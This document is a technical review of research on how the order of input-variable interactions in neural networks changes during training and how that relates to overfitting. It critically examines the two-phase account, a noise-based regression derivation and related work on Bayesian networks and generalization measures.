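Training first removes interactions that come from the network's random starting weights rather than from data. Zhang and colleagues hold that in the growth phase, the network keeps improving its low-order interactions while it learns higher-order ones. Only some of their networks ended up with many medium- and high-order interactions.

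### Following networks through training

Zhang and colleagues report both phases in five image classifiers (LeNet, AlexNet and three sizes of VGG), two small versions of the language model BERT, and DGCNN, a classifier of three-dimensional point clouds. They trained the image classifiers on MNIST, CIFAR-10, the bird photographs or Tiny-ImageNet, the BERT models on the film-review sentences of SST-2, and DGCNN on ShapeNet, a collection of three-dimensional objects. Each network trained for 512 epochs with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights after every small batch of examples.

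Ren and colleagues repeated the experiment later in 2024 with a similar set of networks, most of which trained for 256 epochs. They averaged the interactions over 50 test inputs per network and reported no error bars. Both teams used ten variables per input, such as ten words of a sentence or ten of the 30 clusters into which they had divided a point cloud.

Both teams masked image patches by setting them to zero inside the network, after the second ReLU step in the VGG networks and after the first in AlexNet. A ReLU step turns negative values into zeros. Training changes the layers before this point, so the same patch holds different features at epoch 1 and epoch 100, and zero may be a common value at one epoch and rare at the other. Some of the measured change in interactions could come from these changes in the variables being masked. Masking the pixels would keep the variables fixed throughout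 training.

To make overfitting easier to see, Ren and colleagues also gave random labels to 1% of the training images in MNIST and CIFAR-10 and to 5% of the bird photographs. The growth phase in networks trained on these datasets may partly reflect memorization of the random labels. However, they also report both phases for Tiny-ImageNet, SST-2 and ShapeNet, whose labels they did not change.

In the 2026 overview, Zhang and colleagues describe the same two phases in a VGG-16 trained on Tiny-ImageNet for 256 epochs. They computed interactions on 200 validation images, one from each category. In a related comparison after eight epochs, most of the interaction strength was at low orders, especially orders 1 and 2, and a baseline network trained on other images shared much of it. They now report a strong association between overfitting and the learning of medium- and high-order interactions.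 The overview adds evidence from one network on one dataset, and Quanshi Zhang is an author of all three papers, so a replication by another group with its own code would add more.

Ren and colleagues and the 2026 overview both measured interactions on inputs that the networks had not trained on, so the high-order interactions they found cannot come from memorizing those particular inputs. During the growth phase, a network therefore comes to respond to larger combinations of variables on new data too, though whether those responses help or hurt is a separate question.

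Ren and colleagues suggest using the phases to detect overfitting in individual training examples. If an example's high-order interactions rise, one could drop the example or stop training early. Averages over 50 test inputs do not show whether this would work, because the rise would have to stand out from ordinary fluctuations between epochs for a single example.

### How the phases line up with the loss gap

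In their 2024 paper, Zhang and colleagues defined the end of the removal phase and the start of the growth phase as the epoch when the loss gap began to rise. The growth phase and the widening gap therefore begin together in every network, whatever the interactions do. The group nevertheless treats it as a discovery that the network starts to learn higher-order interactions at about the time the gap opens.

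The alignment is still partly an empirical finding, because the distribution could have reached its simplest point long before or long after the gap opened. Zhang and colleagues report that just before the marked epoch, most networks had lost their high-order interactions and kept only those of the lowest orders.

The published plots show the timing only roughly. Ren and colleagues show each network's distribution at six points in training and describe the removal phase as the change from the second point to the third. A stricter test would find the turning point from the interactions alone, for example as the epoch with the lowest average order, and compare it with the epoch at which the gap opens, across many networks and repeated training runs. A close match would be independent evidence for the alignment.

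Even then, the match would not show that high-order interactions cause the gap, because the gap can widen while the mix of interactions stays the same. Take a classifier with two classes whose log-odds for the correct class are 2.2 on every training input and on 90% of test inputs, and −1 on the other 10%. Suppose that further training simply doubles all its log-odds:

| | Training loss | Test loss | Loss gap |
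|---|---|---|---|
| Original log-odds | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| All log-odds doubled | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

Every interaction also doubles, as does a salience threshold defined as a share of the output. The relative strength of each order stays the same, but the gap grows by about three quarters. Outputs grow during training, so some of the gap in the group's networks could come from rising confidence. One could measure how much by rescaling each saved network's outputs to a common size before computing the losses.

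### What the initial spindle reflects

Zhang and colleagues offer a proof that an untrained network has a spindle-shaped distribution. They assume that all its interactions are random noise drawn from the same bell curve, centred on zero with standard deviation σ. The expected strength of an order is then the number of sets of that order multiplied by a constant. (For positive interactions the constant should be σ/√(2π), where the paper prints √(σ/2π), but this slip does not affect the shape.)

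With ten variables, the total interaction strength peaks at order 5 because there are more sets of five variables than of any other size. Under this assumption, a typical order-5 interaction is no stronger than a typical order-1 interaction.

Ren and colleagues cite this proof for the initial spindle, but their own derivation instead assumes that the outputs have independent errors of equal size. These errors inflate high-order interactions, which moves the peak to order 6. The table compares the resulting shares of total strength for ten variables.

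| Order | Number of sets | Share with equal noise in all interactions | Share with equal noise in all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 45 | 4% | 1% |
| 3 | 120 | 12% | 5% |
| 4 | 210 | 21% | 12% |
| 5 | 252 | 25% | 21% |
| 6 | 210 | 21% | 25% |
| 7 | 120 | 12% | 20% |
| 8 | 45 | 4% | 11% |
| 9 | 10 | 1% | 3% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.5% |

The two shapes look much alike on a bar chart, so a spindle in the plots does not favour either assumption. But the assumptions are incompatible and imply different outputs. If all interactions are independent and equally noisy, each output is a sum of more random terms when more variables are visible. The output on the full input would then typically lie about 32 times as far from the fully masked output as an output with one visible variable does. If the outputs themselves are equally noisy, the two distances would be about the same.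 Measuring these distances in an untrained network would test the assumptions directly.

Neither assumption leads to a sparse description. At a salience threshold of 3%, equal noise in the interactions would make about 450 of the 1,023 AND interactions salient, and equal noise in the outputs would make nearly all of them salient. Both calculations omit the optimizer that divides the output between AND and OR interactions, which would change the counts and perhaps the shape. They also assume that the noise is independent, which is equally doubtful for untrained and trained networks.

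Trained networks can also show a spindle. Zhou and colleagues reported a medium-order peak in networks that had finished training, for which Cheng and colleagues expect a decay-shaped distribution. However, Zhou and colleagues counted AND interactions, while the later papers add up the strengths of AND and OR interactions, so many weak interactions at medium orders weigh less in the later results. Deng and others had earlier found a shortage of interactions of middle complexity, but Zhou and colleagues note that this does not conflict with their finding because the earlier work used a different kind of interaction.

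### Removed or only outgrown

The growth of the outputs also makes the removal phase hard to interpret. The 3% salience threshold that Ren and colleagues use scales with the average difference between the outputs on full and fully masked inputs. An untrained classifier produces similar outputs for almost all inputs, so this difference, and therefore the threshold, is likely to be small at first.

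Suppose the quantity that sets the threshold is 0.1 before training and 5 a few epochs later. If the threshold is recalculated from the formula at each point, it rises from 0.003 to 0.15. A random interaction of size 0.02 is well above the threshold at the start but well below it later, so it then counts as zero even if training has not changed it. Dividing each order's strength by the average across orders can have a similar effect.

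In their 2024 paper, Zhang and colleagues define strength as a sum of effects, without this division. A decline in that sum means the interactions have weakened, unless a rising threshold has excluded them. Plots of the unscaled effects at each order, with no threshold, would show whether training removes the random interactions or only adds much larger ones.

The difference matters little for the network's predictions, because an effect of 0.02 barely changes an output of 5. Either way, the network depends mostly on low-order interactions at the end of this phase. The difference matters more for the claim about mechanism, because the group describes early training as actively eliminating noise.

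Ren and colleagues accept that a network may relearn a few of the removed interactions in the growth phase. In their view this is not a problem, because the initial interactions are meaningless as a whole and the network relearns only those that the data support.

### An earlier account with the order reversed

Four years earlier, members of the group had studied distillation, in which a "student" network learns to reproduce the internal features of a trained "teacher" network. In *Explaining Knowledge Distillation by Quantifying the Knowledge*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2020) argued that a network without a teacher picks up many visual concepts in early epochs and drops the unhelpful ones later, a process they called a detour. Their example is a bird classifier that first uses the head, the belly, the tail and a tree branch, and later stops using the branch.

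These visual concepts are regions of an image, not interactions. To find them, the 2020 team measured how much random noise each cell of a 16-by-16 grid could take before the features in an inner layer changed by more than a set amount. If a cell tolerated clearly less noise than the average background cell, they counted it as one that the network used. They then computed

ρ = (cells used at the end of training) / (cells used at any epoch),

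counting only cells that belong to the object in the picture. A low ρ means that the network dropped many of the cells it had once used.

A VGG-19 trained on the bird photographs without a teacher had a ρ of 0.46 or 0.47 in each of three layers, so it dropped more than half of the cells it had ever used. With a teacher, the values were 0.60, 0.56 and 0.48. The benefit of a teacher was less consistent elsewhere. In one layer of VGG-16, the network trained with a teacher had the lower ρ on two other datasets (0.32 against 0.43, and 0.35 against 0.46). Cheng and colleagues attributed the exceptions to the shallow design of AlexNet and VGG-11, which does not explain the results for VGG-16.

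A low ρ can also come from cells that fluctuate around the cutoff. If a cell has an even chance of passing it at each of ten epochs, it will almost certainly pass at least once, but only half of such cells will pass at the last epoch. The measure would record the other half as discarded, although the network never learned or dropped anything. Because ρ leaves out the background, it would also not register the abandoned branch in the bird example.

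A follow-up, *Quantifying the Knowledge in a DNN to Explain Knowledge Distillation for Classification* (2022), calls the regions "knowledge points" and uses the same measure to make the same claim. According to the paper, a network that learns from scratch cannot directly learn the knowledge points it will finally use, but first learns others and then discards them.

This account and the two-phase account can both be true, because the earlier measure starts after the first epochs of training. It therefore excludes the untrained network's random interactions, which are the ones lost in the removal phase. A network could lose its random interactions first, then learn to use many regions of the image, and later stop using some of them.

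In 2020, Cheng and colleagues also warned that training does not divide precisely into a learning phase and a discarding phase, since a network may do both in the same epoch. This warning applies to the later work too, because the total strength of an order can rise while many individual interactions of that order disappear and others replace them. Researchers would have to follow individual interactions from one epoch to the next to see how much a network discards during the growth phase.

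### The detour through simple interactions

Zhou and colleagues use "detour" in a different sense. They report that a network tends to misrepresent a high-order interaction as a mixture of low-order ones before learning it correctly.

Low-order interactions can approximate a high-order one. Suppose the correct output is 8 when three variables are all present and 0 otherwise, which is a single AND interaction of order 3. Suppose the model can so far use only a constant and interactions of orders 1 and 2. It minimizes the total squared error over all eight masked versions of the input with a constant of 1, an effect of −2 for each variable and an effect of +4 for each pair.

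| Variables present | Right output | Output of the low-order model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Any one | 0 | −1 |
| Any two | 0 | 1 |
| All three | 8 | 7 |

The model is off by only 1 in each case, although it lacks the one interaction that defines the task. To become exact, it has to add an order-3 interaction of 8 and also bring all six low-order effects back to zero. Learning the complex rule therefore means undoing the simple approximation. The sum of absolute effects falls from 18 to 8 in the process. (Networks normally train on complete inputs and not on masked ones, so they need not follow this path exactly.)

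The example suggests a test that the two-phase papers could include. If detours are common, many low-order interactions should shrink during the growth phase as higher-order ones replace them. Plots of relative strength cannot show this, because the share of low-order interactions falls when high-order ones grow, even if their strength does not.

Zhou and colleagues argue that the detour explains both why high-order interactions are hard to learn and why they generalize poorly. It fits the first claim well, since a network that has already found a good approximation gains little from learning the exact rule and would have to undo much of what it has learned. The detour alone doesn't explain the second, because in the example the model that completes it has the right rule and makes no errors, while the one that stops halfway makes small errors on every input. A detour leads to poor generalization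 only if the network ends up with the wrong high-order interaction, for instance because it has too few examples to identify the right one.

They also compared networks that had the same architecture but overfitted to different degrees, and found that the less overfitted ones usually learned low-order interactions faster. This agrees with the two-phase account, but it does not show whether one caused the other. Data that make overfitting more likely, such as data with many wrong labels, may also make the simple patterns harder to find.

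### Three phases and the removal test

*Quantifying and Analyzing the Generalization Power of a DNN* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the technical report that introduced matching with a baseline network, divides training into three phases. It tracks the share of the total salient effect that comes from generalizable interactions. Before training, most interactions had no match in the baseline network, and positive and negative effects largely cancelled out. Both findings support the view that the initial interactions are random.

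Their first phase corresponds to the removal phase, and the generalizable share rises during it. The other two phases divide the growth phase. In the second phase, the network learns both low-order and higher-order interactions, the generalizable share falls, and the test loss keeps decreasing, though more slowly than the training loss. In the final phase, the network has learned nearly all its low-order interactions and adds only high-order ones. The training loss continues to fall while the test loss stays flat or rises.

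He and colleagues then tested whether non-generalizable interactions are responsible for the loss gap. They subtracted the effects of these interactions from the network's output on each input, converted the result back into a probability and recomputed the losses. The gap shrank considerably, mostly because the training loss rose, while the test loss hardly changed. They ran the test on the nine image and language models they had used for matching, and concluded that non-generalizable interactions are the fundamental cause of overfitting.

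These experiments appear only in the first version of the report. The revision of 21 May 2025 ends after the definition of a generalizable interaction and says it was released "just for the citation" ahead of a research paper. Its abstract still says that experiments verify the conclusion. More than a year later, the 2026 overview by Zhang and colleagues cites the technical report as the source of the matching method.

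The test's definition of "non-generalizable" makes a smaller gap likely. The baseline network was trained on the test inputs but not on the training inputs. On a test input, it has learned the correct answer, so interactions that support this answer are likely to have a match in the baseline. Interactions that support a wrong answer are less likely to have one, and removing them lowers the test loss. On a training input, only the network under study has learned the answer, so keeping only the interactions it shares with the baseline moves its training loss towards its loss on unseen data.

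The pattern that He and colleagues found can also arise without any selection, if every interaction is weakened equally, whether or not it generalizes. Halving the doubled log-odds in the earlier example of a two-class classifier has this effect. The training loss rises from 0.01 to 0.11 while the test loss barely changes, from 0.22 to 0.23, so the gap falls from 0.21 to 0.12. Removing a large part of the effects that support the correct class would weaken confident predictions in much the same way.

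Three changes would make the test more informative. Researchers could remove randomly chosen interactions with the same total effect, to see how much of the change comes from weaker outputs alone. They could train the baseline network on a third set of data, so that it has seen neither the training nor the test inputs. They could also remove interactions by order, such as all those above order 4, whether or not the baseline network has them. He and colleagues selected interactions by matching them against the baseline network's, not by order, so even a clear result from their test would not show whether the high-order ones produce the gap.

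## The noise-based derivation of the two phases

In the abstract of their 2024 paper, Ren and colleagues say they "mathematically prove the two-phase dynamics of interactions". They treat training as a steady fall in noise. While the noise is high, a network does best by relying on low-order interactions. As the noise falls, higher-order interactions become worth learning. Some steps in the argument are theorems, but those that connect the mathematics to actual training are assumptions.

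| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| The output on every masked input is a weighted sum of triggers, one for each set of input variables | Theorem |
| Training fits the weights to the finished network's outputs on all masked inputs | Assumption |
| Noise in the network's parameters falls steadily during training | Assumption |
| Independent noise in the outputs gives an interaction a variance that doubles with each order | Lemma |
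| The noise in the triggers follows the same law and is independent from one trigger to the next | Assumption |
| A closed formula gives the best weights at each noise level | Theorem |
| Less noise shifts the balance towards higher orders | Proposition, checked numerically |
| Without noise, the weights equal those of the finished network | Theorem |

### From triggers to a regression

The derivation starts from universal matching and considers only AND interactions. For each set T of input variables, the trigger J_T is 1 if every variable in T is present and 0 otherwise. The weight w_T is the effect of the AND interaction on T. The network's output on the masked input that shows only the variables in S is then

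v(S) = Σ w_T · J_T(S), summed over all sets T.

The empty set's trigger is always 1, and its weight is the output on the fully masked input. In the "not good" example, the weights are 0 for the empty set, −1 for "not", 2 for "good" and −4 for the pair.

Ren and colleagues then treat learning as a linear regression, choosing the weights that minimize the average squared difference between the weighted sum and a target. The targets are the finished network's outputs on all 2^n masked versions of one input. The solution, written w*, is the finished network's own set of interactions.

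The derivation models a network in the middle of training by adding random noise to each trigger. For a trigger of order k, the noise has mean zero and variance 2^k · σ², where σ² is the noise level. The derivation treats the weights that minimize the expected squared error at a given σ² as the state of the network at some point in training. A higher σ² corresponds to an earlier point in the growth phase.

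### Ridge regression and the closed form

The expected squared error on one masked input is

(y − Σ w_T · J_T)² + Σ 2^|T| · σ² · w_T²,

where y is the target. The first part is the ordinary error. The second comes from the noise and grows with the square of each weight, so a large weight on a noisy trigger is costly.

Minimizing an error plus a penalty on squared weights is called ridge regression. With a single weight w, a target of 3 and a penalty of λw², the best weight is 3 / (1 + λ). It is 3 when λ is 0, 1.5 when λ is 1 and 0.3 when λ is 9. The penalty shrinks weights but does not usually make them exactly zero. Ordinary ridge regression applies the same λ to every weight, but here the penalty doubles with each order.

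The solution for all weights together is

ŵ = (JᵀJ + 2^n · D)⁻¹ · JᵀJ · w*,

where J is a table of zeros and ones with a row for each masked input and a column for each trigger, Jᵀ is the same table with rows and columns exchanged, and D has the noise variances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

To show that the matrix has an inverse, the published proof mistakenly equates the product of the eigenvalues of JᵀJ with the product of its diagonal entries. With one input variable, the first product is 1 and the second is 2. The theorem still holds, because J has ones on its diagonal and only zeros above it when its rows and columns are ordered from small sets to large ones, so it has an inverse.

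High-order effects have a second disadvantage besides the noise. A trigger of order k is on in only one of every 2^k masked inputs, so fewer targets depend on its weight. With each order, the penalty doubles and the number of these targets halves, so the penalty relative to this evidence quadruples. At σ² = 0.001, this relative penalty is 0.004 at order 1, about 1 at order 5 and about 1,000 at order 10. If the triggers did not overlap, the network would learn order-1 effects almost completely, order-5 effects at about half their strength and order-10 effects hardly at all.

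### An example with two variables

Suppose an input has two variables, and that in the finished network each has an effect of 1 and the pair also has an effect of 1. The output is 0 when both are masked, 1 when either is present and 3 when both are. By symmetry the two single-variable effects are always equal. With a for the weight of the empty set, b for each single-variable effect and c for the pair effect, the best weights solve

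(4 + 4σ²)a + 4b + c = 5

2a + (3 + 8σ²)b + c = 4

a + 2b + (1 + 16σ²)c = 3.

| Noise level σ² | Empty set | Each single variable | Pair | Single ÷ pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 1.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.02 | 0.81 | 1.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As the noise falls, the single-variable effects approach their final size before the pair effect does. At σ² = 0.01 they slightly exceed their final size, because they make up for part of the missing pair effect.

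This pattern depends on the assumption that noise variance doubles with each increase in order. If every trigger had the same noise variance, the values in the last column would be 1.15, 0.95, 0.97 and 1. The single-variable effects would be only slightly ahead at the highest noise level, and the pair would be ahead at the next two.

### What Proposition 1 leaves open

Proposition 1 uses the closed form to compare interactions of different orders. The formula makes each learned effect ŵ_T a weighted sum of the final effects in w*. Ren and colleagues prove that the Euclidean norm of the coefficients in this sum is the same for all interactions of the same order. The proposition adds that the norm is greater for lower orders than for higher ones, and that the ratio of the lower-order norm to the higher-order norm falls steadily as the noise falls.

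They did not prove the proposition. They computed the ratio between neighbouring orders for several numbers of input variables, and in every case it fell as σ² decreased. The two limits are easy to derive. In the limit of very high noise, the ratio between any two neighbouring orders is √10, or about 3.2, for any number of variables. Without noise, every length is 1, so the ratio is also 1. The steady fall between these limits is plausible, but only the computed cases support it.

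The larger gap is between these lengths and the strength of actual interactions, because only the latter depends on what the finished network has learned. The table compares two finished networks with two input variables each. One has only single-variable effects of 1, and the other has only a pair effect of 1.

| Noise level σ² | Ratio of lengths | Only single effects at the end: each single, pair | Only a pair effect at the end: each single, pair |
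|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 0.19, 0.07 | 0.07, 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.54, 0.21 | 0.21, 0.23 |
| 0.01 | 1.4 | 0.85, 0.16 | 0.16, 0.64 |
| 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

The ratio of lengths falls, as the proposition requires. But in the network that ends with only single-variable effects, those effects are first 2.7 times as large as the pair effect, then 2.5 times, then 5.2 times, and by the end the pair effect is gone. The balance shifts towards low orders late in training, which is the opposite of a growth phase. The formula therefore implies a growth phase only for networks that end up with enough high-order interactions, and it doesn't explain why a network would end up with them.

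In the other network, the single-variable effects rise to about 0.2 and then vanish as the pair effect replaces them. This is the detour that Zhou and colleagues describe. The formula gives a value for every interaction at every noise level, so researchers could test whether low-order interactions that are absent from the finished network appear temporarily during training.

### The step from output noise to trigger noise

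The doubling law comes from the lemma about outputs and describes the noise in an interaction. But the regression needs the noise in the trigger, which is the noise in the interaction divided by the interaction's weight w_T. The lemma includes this division, but the assumption that follows leaves it out and gives every trigger of order k a variance of 2^k · σ².

Keeping the division would change the result. If w_T is the weight that the regression is fitting, the penalty for that interaction becomes

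w_T² · 2^k · σ² / w_T² = 2^k · σ²,

which is the same for every nonzero weight. A constant penalty favours no weight over any other, so the fit would recover the finished network's interactions at every noise level, and there would be no dynamics to explain. This agrees with a basic fact about regression: noise that is simply added to the output makes the error larger but does not change which weights are best on average.

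One could instead divide by w*_T, the final value of w_T. The penalty would then be 2^k · σ² · (w_T / w*_T)², which is larger for interactions that are weak in the trained network. Strong high-order interactions could then emerge before weak low-order ones, so order alone would no longer determine which interactions emerge first.

Ren and colleagues give two reasons for their version. The lemma shows that noise grows exponentially with order, and experiments on several networks had found similar growth. Both support the idea that noise is greater at high orders, but neither shows that noise acts on the triggers in a way that penalizes large weights.

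The assumption of independence also conflicts with the lemma. The output with only A present and the fully masked output are both used to calculate the effect of a variable A and the effect of the pair A and B, but each output has opposite signs in the two calculations. Independent noise in the outputs therefore gives the two effects a correlation of −0.71. Ren and colleagues present independence as a simplification and rely on the fit to real networks to justify it.

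### Training as falling noise

Ren and colleagues argue that training gradually removes noise from a network's weights. They regard the random weights of an untrained network as pure noise, which training replaces with meaningful values. They also cite the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains a much smaller one that could learn the task about as well by itself. In their reading, training suppresses most of the noisy parameters and keeps a few meaningful ones.

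This makes a general decline in noise plausible, but it does not define σ² in a measurable way. A random weight stays the same from one masked input to the next, so a further argument is needed to explain why it acts like independent noise in the outputs. Ren and colleagues also trained their networks with a constant learning rate, so the training schedule did not itself reduce the randomness of the updates. They acknowledge that they do not know how σ² relates to the course of training, and say that it probably does not fall linearly with the number of epochs.

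The derivation gives the best weights at each noise level, but it does not model gradient descent, so it does not show whether a network reaches those weights or how long that takes. The regression also uses all 2^n masked inputs, while the real networks were trained on complete inputs with labels. Theories that model gradient descent can derive an order of learning without separately assuming that noise falls.

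Ren and colleagues treat the removal phase more briefly. They take the initial spindle-shaped distribution from the earlier paper on the two phases, and describe the phase as movement from these random interactions to the best weights at a high noise level. They give no equation for this movement. The formula also cannot describe the untrained network, because high noise leads to mostly low-order interactions and the untrained network has mostly medium-order ones.

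A related difficulty arises at the start of the growth phase. If the network's triggers are noisy at that point, the measured interactions should also contain the noise. In the two-variable example at σ² = 1, the pair effect of 0.12 would come with noise of about 0.23, and the noise would grow relative to the effect as the order increases. Yet the measured networks have almost no high-order interactions at that stage. The predicted distributions include only the best weights and omit the noise.

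### How much the fit to real networks proves

The main evidence for the derivation is its fit to the networks in which Ren and colleagues observed the two phases. For each input, they took the salient interactions of the finished network as w*, calculated ŵ at different noise levels, and compared the strength at each order with that of the real network during the growth phase. The two distributions match well in their charts. The measured distributions include OR interactions, but the researchers repeat the comparison in an appendix with AND interactions alone, and the match is also good.

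The comparison takes w* from the finished network and uses it to account for that same network's earlier training. Without noise, the formula returns w* exactly, so it reproduces the last distribution by construction, apart from interactions below the salience threshold. Ren and colleagues justify these targets with earlier findings that different networks trained for the same task learn similar interactions. If so, they could run a harder test by taking w* from one network and using it to match the growth phase of another.

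They also choose σ² at each epoch to give the best match. With only one adjustable number for ten bars, the formula could have failed to fit, so the match is some evidence that high-order interactions develop together in a regular way. The best-fitting noise levels also decline over training, as the account requires.

However, a much simpler rule might do as well. It would multiply the final strength at order k by r^k, with r refitted at each epoch. When r is small, almost all the remaining strength is at low orders, and when r is 1, the result is the final distribution. If the final strengths at orders 1 to 4 are 40, 30, 20 and 10, setting r to 0.5 gives about 20, 7.5, 2.5 and 0.6. This rule uses no noise, regression or doubling law. The published comparison has no such baseline, so it cannot show that the noise model explains more than a general tendency for higher orders to grow later.

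Individual interactions would provide a more demanding test, because the simpler rule shrinks each one towards zero, while the noise model allows low-order effects to overshoot or appear temporarily. Researchers could also choose σ² on half of the inputs and test the predictions on the other half.

The derivation also reveals little about overfitting because it uses the finished network's interactions as targets. Ren and colleagues say in a footnote that these interactions probably include overfitted patterns. For the same w*, the formula gives the same sequence whether the network has learned only the right rule or memorized its training data. Linking the sequence to overfitting therefore requires separate evidence that high-order interactions generalize poorly.

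In another appendix, they say the account is meant to cover what different architectures have in common. They leave to future work the question of how the architecture affects the length of each phase and the final state. Since w* carries all the information about the architecture and the data, answering that question would provide most of what is needed to predict overfitting in advance.

### Noise in the weights of Bayesian networks

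The noise model applies more directly to networks whose weights really are random. A Bayesian neural network learns a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single number. To classify an input, it draws several sets of weights, runs the resulting networks and averages their probabilities. If noise discourages high-order interactions, such a network should have fewer of them.

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2023) argued for this result in *Bayesian Neural Networks Avoid Encoding Complex and Perturbation-Sensitive Concepts*, a year before the paper on training dynamics. They studied only mean-field Bayesian networks, in which each weight independently follows its own normal distribution. They first replaced the random weights with random changes to the input and lower-layer features. They then showed that such changes disturb high-order interactions more than low-order ones, and concluded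 that high-order interactions are harder for a network to learn.

To replace noise in the weights with noise in the inputs and lower layers, they gave an ordinary network the average weights of a trained Bayesian one and adjusted the added noise layer by layer until the two networks' features had similar distributions. They measured the remaining difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. In the last layer it was between 0.06 and 0.16 for four networks, compared with 4.5 to 21.4 for a crude alternative that gave every feature the same normal distribution. Noise in the inputs and lower layers can therefore imitate noise in the weights of a trained network. The comparison does not test whether training with one kind of noise is equivalent to training with the other, but the proof assumes that it roughly is.

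The proof that high-order interactions are more sensitive uses the same Taylor series that Zhou and colleagues used and reaches the same variance formula. In experiments with image and tabular data, the variance of interactions rose roughly exponentially with order, both when the team added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the inputs and when they drew new weights.

Under this law, noise increases nearly linearly with order when the random changes are small compared with the effect of masking, whereas in the later derivation it doubles with each order however low the noise level is. The 2023 result therefore supports more noise at higher orders but not a fixed doubling throughout training. Its proof also requires the output to equal its Taylor series around the masked input. This is generally untrue of networks with ReLUs, because their response to the input changes abruptly where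 a ReLU switches on.

The team connect sensitivity with learning through a regression on a single input with a single target. If the triggers vary independently, the best weight for each interaction is proportional to its trigger's mean divided by its trigger's variance. For small changes, this makes an order-10 interaction about a tenth as strong as an order-1 interaction, whatever the network is supposed to learn. Many combinations of interactions produce the same output on one complete input, and noise favours the most stable of them. The later derivation avoids this limitation by using targets for all masked inputs, which determine a unique set of interactions when there is no noise.

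The experiments compare Bayesian and ordinary networks in three ways:

- The team trained Bayesian networks and built ordinary ones from their average weights.
- They trained ordinary networks and made them Bayesian by adding variance to the weights, using the average variance in each layer of the earlier Bayesian networks.
- They trained a LeNet of each type on CIFAR-10 separately and compared the two at equal training accuracy.

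High-order interactions were much weaker in the Bayesian network in every comparison. Only the comparison between separately trained networks could reflect a difference in what they learned. In the others, the ordinary network was built from the Bayesian network's average weights, so at least part of the effect arises when the Bayesian network averages its predictions.

Averaging can weaken high-order interactions without any change in learning. The team averaged probabilities over ten sampled networks, which reduces irregularities that differ between the networks. These irregularities affect high-order interactions most. Averaged probabilities are also less extreme. If half of the networks give the correct class a probability of 0.99 and half give it 0.5, the average probability is 0.745, which has log-odds of 1.1, whereas the average of the networks' log-odds is 2.3. This reduces effects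 at all orders, so comparing relative strengths would be more informative than comparing absolute strengths.

Ren and colleagues stress in this paper that Bayesian networks can still learn complex interactions. If a task requires them, the network has to reduce the variance of its weights. Researchers can test this prediction because they can read the variances directly from a trained Bayesian network. They could train networks on tasks that require interactions of different orders and see whether the variances fall as the required order rises.

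### Are unstable interactions harder to learn?

In 2023, Liu, Deng and colleagues extended the argument to ordinary networks in *Towards the Difficulty for a Deep Neural Network to Learn Concepts*. The noise here stands for natural variation in the data, such as a change in an object's shape or angle. They treat each trigger as an input to a linear model. If a trigger behaves consistently across examples of a category, the model can easily learn its weight. High-order triggers vary more, so they should be harder to learn.

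They tested eight networks: AlexNet, VGG-11 and a ResNet on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, and one five-layer network each on the census and television-news data. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the inputs, the variance of the interactions rose roughly exponentially with order. They also measured the consistency of each interaction within a category by dividing the size of its average effect by its standard deviation across inputs. For example, effects of 2, 2, 1 and 3 on four images give a consistency of 2.8, while effects of 3, −2, 2 and −1 give 0.24. Throughout training, low-order interactions were usually more consistent than high-order ones, and they changed less relative to their size when the inputs changed slightly.

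To find out which interactions a network learns first, Liu and colleagues compared the interactions at each epoch with those at the end of training, using the overlap measure that Zhou and colleagues used for training and test data. Low-order interactions usually resembled their final values earlier than high-order ones. This evidence about the sequence of learning does not depend on choosing a noise level, and it covers ResNets, which were not used to fit the noise model.

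Low-order interactions can also resemble those of the final network earlier because the weights keep changing slightly until training stops, and small changes in the outputs alter high-order interactions more than low-order ones. The overlap at high orders would stay low until the last epoch even if the network had learned those interactions long before. Comparing two epochs near the end of training, after the loss has levelled off, would show how much of the difference between orders comes from this continuing change.

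The experiments also do not separate the effect of an interaction's order from the effect of its stability. High-order interactions are less stable and appear later in training, but both could result from something else, such as the small number of examples that contain any given combination of many variables. Researchers could construct data in which some high-order combinations appear in the same form in every example of a category, while some low-order ones vary. If instability is what makes learning difficult, networks should learn the stable high-order combinations before the varying low-order ones.

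Liu and colleagues caution that order does not measure difficulty for people, who recognize a large ball as easily as a small one. In their example, a network has to check that all the ball's pixels have the same colour, so the large ball requires an interaction among more pixels and is harder to learn. The idea that a network learns the large ball later because of its order depends on an assumption about how the network processes the shape. A network that builds a large shape from smaller parts might not face the same difficulty.

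## Whether interaction complexity predicts how well a network generalizes

The order of a network's interactions tends to rise as the network trains and its loss gap widens. This observation could support claims of quite different strength, and each requires its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| High-order interactions accompany overfitting within one network | Measurements over the course of training, with separate criteria for interactions and for overfitting |
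| Networks or inputs with higher-order interactions generalize worse than others | Correct rankings across many networks that differ in several ways, compared with the rankings that rival measures give |
| High-order interactions cause poor generalization | Experiments that change the order of the interactions and little else |

Most of the group's evidence concerns single networks. Evidence that interaction complexity can rank networks by how well they generalize would be more useful in practice, because it could help people choose between networks. So would evidence that interaction complexity affects generalization, because training methods could then target it.

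### The standard set by other measures

Interaction order is one of many proposed predictors of generalization. Norm measures use the size of a network's weights, on the idea that larger weights allow more complicated functions. Flatness measures use the rise in loss when the weights change slightly, and a small rise is taken as a sign of good generalization.

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) compared more than 40 such measures in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained over 10,000 convolutional networks, systematically varying common training settings, and found surprising failures among the measures. They also noted that most papers proposing a measure test it on only a few models, so its success may not carry over to other settings.

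Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) built on that study in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, but argued that the earlier study's methods could hide both failures and successes. They proposed judging measures by distributional robustness, meaning whether their predictions hold up across different settings. Suppose a measure ranks 95% of pairs correctly when the networks differ in depth, but only 35% when they differ in learning rate. Its average of 65% would hide that it does worse than chance for learning rates.

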